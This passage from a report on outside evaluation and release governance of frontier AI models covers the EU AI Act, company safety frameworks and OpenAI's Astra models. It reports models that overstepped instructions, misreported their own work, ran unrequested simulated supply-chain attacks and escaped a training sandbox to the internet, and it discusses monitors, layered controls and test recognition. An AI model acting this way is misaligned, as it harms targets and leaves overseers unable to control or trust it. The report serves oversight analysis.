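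| Regime | Who must be evaluated | By whom | With what access | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | The developer; also the AI Office or its appointed experts if the Commission decides | Interface, other technical means and source code, on demand | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model |
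| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Signatories with such models | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Appropriate to the test, with 20 business days as a guide | It must show in another way that it complies with the Act |
| State laws: California in force, New York from January 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 | Large developers | The developer decides in California and New York; an independent auditor in Illinois | No minimum in California | Penalties in California and New York for failing to publish or report, but not for turning an evaluator away |
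| White House Accord, voluntary | The companies that signed | Independent evaluators | Left to the companies | No legal penalty |
| UK AISI and US CAISI agreements, voluntary | Nobody | Government testers | Whatever the developer agrees to | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, not passed | Large and very large developers | An auditor every year; a licensed verifier for the very largest | Unredacted records at any time for verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

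None of these regimes requires a developer to get an outsider's approval before an ordinary release. The Commission can act against a model already on sale, and the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency suspension, but a developer that disagrees with its evaluators about a lesser risk can still release the model. Of the American proposals described here, only Cantwell's would require an audit before release.

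The rules also don't guarantee three things that evaluators most often lack: a helpful-only version of the model, a set of checkpoints, and a binding minimum number of days before release. Charnock and colleagues include all three in the lowest of their three proposed access levels. Giving SecureBio four days with Astra broke no American law. Only the Commission can choose an evaluator against a developer's wishes, and even the FRONTIER Act would let the developer hire the evaluator.

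A model used only inside the company that developed it receives the least outside scrutiny. California collects summaries of the developer's own assessments, but no law in force requires outsiders to test such a model before staff and agents start using it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to requiring this because its verifiers would examine how the largest companies monitor and control risk, and its emergency orders would cover internal use.

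## How results become a release decision

No law requires outside approval for an ordinary release, so developers usually act on test results through their own safety frameworks. Company staff interpret the results, and executives decide how to respond. In the best-documented cases of 2026, outside findings changed a model's protections or its release schedule, but none stopped a release.

### OpenAI's process

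OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose latest known version is from April 2025, sets two danger levels. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Staff compare the test results with these levels. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Outside evaluators can supply evidence for the comparison but have no vote.

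The comparison can be disputed. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts had accused OpenAI of omitting required protections against misalignment from GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The experts couldn't make OpenAI accept their reading. That defence would be harder to use for the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, which reportedly operated on their own for days.

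It also became unclear who at OpenAI does this work. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had noted that the framework did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities, the most dangerous level. OpenAI therefore had to work out the details while already developing a model that might be at that level.

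OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the newer process. A model needs a safety review before it leaves sealed research environments for use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. This is an improvement on testing just before launch. But OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. If executives overruled the group's advice, the public might never find out.

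OpenAI addresses its legal duties in California and the EU in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers released models, and some internal models where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the same structure.

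Risk reports are central to the new policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, each report must estimate the overall risk and the marginal risk, and explain why Anthropic decided to continue. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival already sells a model that gives criminals the same help with hacking, a new Claude model might add little risk even though the overall risk is high. Anthropic could then report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable and still release its model.

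Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help choose its directors, must both approve any decision that rests partly on marginal risk. The policy doesn't require this for other decisions, which leaves them to management.

The case for considering marginal risk is that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone if less careful ones carry on. But every developer can use the same argument. If five companies each conclude that their model adds little to the risk from the other four, all five will release, and the overall risk will stay high. The double approval is a useful check on this reasoning, although both approving bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

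The policy also has rules on how to choose outside reviewers for risk reports, what access they get and what their reviews contain. METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct its reports, but Anthropic remained free to disagree with METR.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. If a model reaches one, staff write an argument that its protections are adequate, and an internal governance body must accept the argument before general release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development or release, and all three developers intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Outside review has grown since then, but none of these arrangements binds the company to an outsider's findings, which only a public authority can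 do by using its legal powers.

### When a test can change the decision

Evaluators' access affects how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. The test raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models. It catches 60% of dangerous models when evaluators have shallow access and 90% when they have deeper access.

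| | Test that catches 60% | Test that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 40 of 895, or 4.5% | 10 of 865, or 1.2% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 60 of 105, or 57% | 90 of 135, or 67% |

Now suppose the developer will release the model only if the chance of danger is below 2%. Without a test, it would hold the model back. The weaker test can't change that decision, because even a clean result leaves the chance at 4.5%. A clean result from the better test lowers the chance to 1.2%, so the developer can release the model.

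At the other extreme, a developer that would accept an 80% chance of danger would release the model whatever the result of either test, though the results might still inform the public. A developer can check in advance whether a test could affect its decision by writing down what it will do after each possible result and seeing whether the answers differ.

Two weak tests can sometimes be as informative as one strong test. If two groups each catch 60% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, clean results from both lower the chance that a model is dangerous to 1.9%. If both groups miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise tests, the second clean result adds almost no information.

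In practice nobody knows these rates precisely, and the starting estimate is also a judgement. A developer that initially estimates a 1% chance of danger is already below its 2% limit, so it may think outside tests are unnecessary. Developers usually choose the starting estimate, the limit and the evaluator's access themselves.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The estimate was unlikely to affect the release because OpenAI's capability thresholds describe what a model can do, not how many hours of work it can complete. OpenAI reported METR's work in its system card, but there is no sign that either figure changed its decision.

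The estimate could have mattered to the release decision only if OpenAI had chosen a limit and a way of scoring cheating before the test. With a limit of 100 hours, for example, whether Sol passed would have depended entirely on how cheating was scored.

Other outsiders influenced Sol's safeguards and schedule, but OpenAI decided whether to release it. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that outside testers reported. It also began with a limited preview because the US government asked it to, though the government may not have been acting on any test result.

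### GPT-6 Astra and the British tests

The first known warning about Astra came from OpenAI's own tests. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The company also promised to ask government agencies and independent groups to evaluate the model's hacking abilities before release.

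OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in early September and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. According to its launch announcement, a limited group of organisations received the model first. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI's own results clearly affected how it developed and released Astra, but whether outsiders' results did is much less clear. SecureBio had only four business days to test the model's abilities in biology. Government testers may have influenced the rating or the restrictions in private, but the public accounts don't establish this.

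On 28 September AISI reported a worrying result from a pre-release version of Astra. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software or services it relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the attacks took place in simulations and did not touch real systems.

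The public learned of this finding 25 days after the rollout began. The public record does not establish when AISI told OpenAI. If OpenAI knew before 3 September, it released the model anyway, perhaps because the classifiers would be on. If it learned later, the result could not have affected the initial decision to release it.

Refusing advanced hacking requests mainly makes it harder for a criminal to use Astra for an attack. It does less to prevent the danger in AISI's result, which is that a model attacks someone while doing an innocent task. Classifiers and monitoring might still stop such an attack, but a test with the classifiers off can't show how often they would.

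### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day of AISI's report, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In a Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

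The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the model would exceed its instructions. Jain said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Of the three models, GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result changing a release decision. The evidence came from inside OpenAI, and the published explanations don't credit an outside evaluator. The result concerned how the model tended to behave, rather than the capabilities that the framework's High and Critical levels cover.

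Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press accounts give neither its scores nor a definition of the bar. Outsiders can't tell how narrowly it failed, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which had exceeded its instructions in AISI's tests, would have passed. If OpenAI mainly compares each model with the previous one, a fault in an early model could come to be accepted in later ones.

OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it might appear, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and planned to train future models from the same base. Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a planned product after bad internal results, but not what it would do without a good alternative to sell.

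### Staged access, safeguards, pauses and withdrawal

A developer with a worrying result can do several things short of abandoning the model.

Staged access starts with a small group of users, as with Sol and Astra. If something goes wrong, fewer people are affected, and the developer can learn from real use before expanding access. This works only if the developer monitors use closely and leaves enough time between stages. It doesn't address the risks from theft of the weights or from the developer's own use of the model.

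Added safeguards suit a specific danger, such as a jailbreak or a harmful type of request, but they have to match the fault, as AISI's Astra result illustrates. They can also require a lot of computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

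A pause in training gives staff time to fix a problem before the model becomes more capable. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI paused training again after an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

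Both pauses came after OpenAI found a problem. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed training its next model as a precaution, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Outsiders can check whether training starts later, but they would need inside access to judge whether the delay made the model safer.

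Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A wait would let evaluators test a model before it influenced its successors, which testing before public release can't guarantee. The 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues want for testing would fit within 60 days but not 14.

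A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or stolen. Withdrawal also becomes harder once customers rely on the model, so the same evidence meets more resistance after release than it would have before.

Stopping a training run can take hours, even after a monitor raises an alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. Mint reported that on 20 September the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. It isn't clear whether the alert had the highest priority.

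In November, OpenAI introduced a system that halts a research model within 35 seconds after a person or a monitor decides to stop it, according to the company's *Control Room*. The system blocks the model's requests to generate more text, and if it fails, it blocks all of them. It would have shortened the September incident only if someone had made the decision to stop the model sooner.

### Safety cases before training continues

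The September incident strengthened the argument for requiring evidence before a training run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that they could help companies and regulators, but that more work was needed before they could substantially inform decisions.

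A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it did, and that staff would stop it before it did serious harm. The September agent did reach the internet, which disproved the first claim, but the monitor noticed, which supports the second. The third is harder to assess, because the agent did little known damage but had hours in which it might have done more.

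Several layers of protection are safer than one, but they add less safety if they tend to fail together. Suppose a model trying to escape gets past the sandbox in 10% of attempts, and the monitor misses 10% of attempts. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attempts succeed unnoticed. If a model capable enough to get past the sandbox also fools the monitor half the time, the figure is 5%. A good safety case has to cover how likely the layers are to fail together, as well as how well each one works.

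On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A new model may behave in ways its predecessors did not, so past evidence is a weaker guide.

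The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the evidence OpenAI had in mind. Developers should measure whether a model recognises tests and set levels at which the run must stop. They should keep tamper-proof transcripts, which would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, and have strong models attack the sandbox to find its weaknesses. The programs that score a model should not see its chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its reasoning.

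OpenAI's guidelines would also make the executives responsible for a run answer for its safety case and for any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This could counter the pressure to finish quickly. But executives whose reviews depend on having few incidents may become reluctant to classify something as an incident, so someone else should make that decision.

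By November OpenAI had turned part of the proposal into a rule. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI can enforce this because the system that stops models can also block unauthorised jobs. The rule doesn't make a weak safety case stronger, so outsiders would need to read some of the approved cases, and preferably some rejected ones, to judge how demanding OpenAI is.

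The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. thezvi thought following them fully would be far better than current practice but still not enough for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, because a dangerous model may do something that isn't on the list. He also wanted developers to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That would give them much more evidence, because they would not have to wait for a safeguard to fail.

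### Whether outsiders should have a veto

OpenAI's guidelines would give each senior reviewer the power to stop a training run. These reviewers include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would extend the power to the board and technical staff, so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management.

Giving more reviewers a veto stops more dangerous runs but also more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers would stop 60% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. If their errors were unrelated, together they would stop 94% of the dangerous runs and 14% of the safe ones. But colleagues who read the same safety case and answer to the same chief executive are likely to make some of the same mistakes. An outsider with different evidence and a different employer could therefore add more protection than another executive.

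The commercial argument for an outside veto is that developers profit from a release while the public bears much of the risk. OpenAI says its latest pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers were meeting comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A veto that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution.

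Some proposals would give this power to the state. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules. That is a fair objection to singling out one company, but it leaves open whether outside verification should come before release.

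On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a broader system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It could also block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic's much narrower October draft bill would have allowed a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

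The November version could stop a dangerous model earlier, but only if someone could reliably measure the model's abilities. Under a similar proposal from OpenAI, developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set limit. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to help define the limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, so it doesn't yet give outsiders a veto.

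There are good reasons not to give a private evaluator an absolute veto today. In the invented example, 45 of the 105 alarms from the weaker test came from safe models, so stopping a release after every alarm would be wrong 43% of the time. Evaluators with a veto might also become too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delayed medical discovery. Or they might become too lenient, if the developer could replace them or end their access. The developer could also use an evaluator's approval to deflect blame for any harm the model caused.

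A veto would probably not have changed the outcome of METR's reviews of Anthropic, because METR agreed each time that catastrophic risk was low. A veto would have mattered more for Astra if AISI had been able to finish its tests before release and had judged the model unsafe.

A temporary hold would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, because the evaluator would need less certainty and the company would still make the final decision unless a public authority intervened. A qualified evaluator with a serious finding could delay a release for a fixed number of days while the developer responded in writing and its board voted. The hold would need a limit on how often an evaluator could use it, or repeated delays could amount to a veto. Evaluators would also need to receive the model early enough to find the problem before launch.
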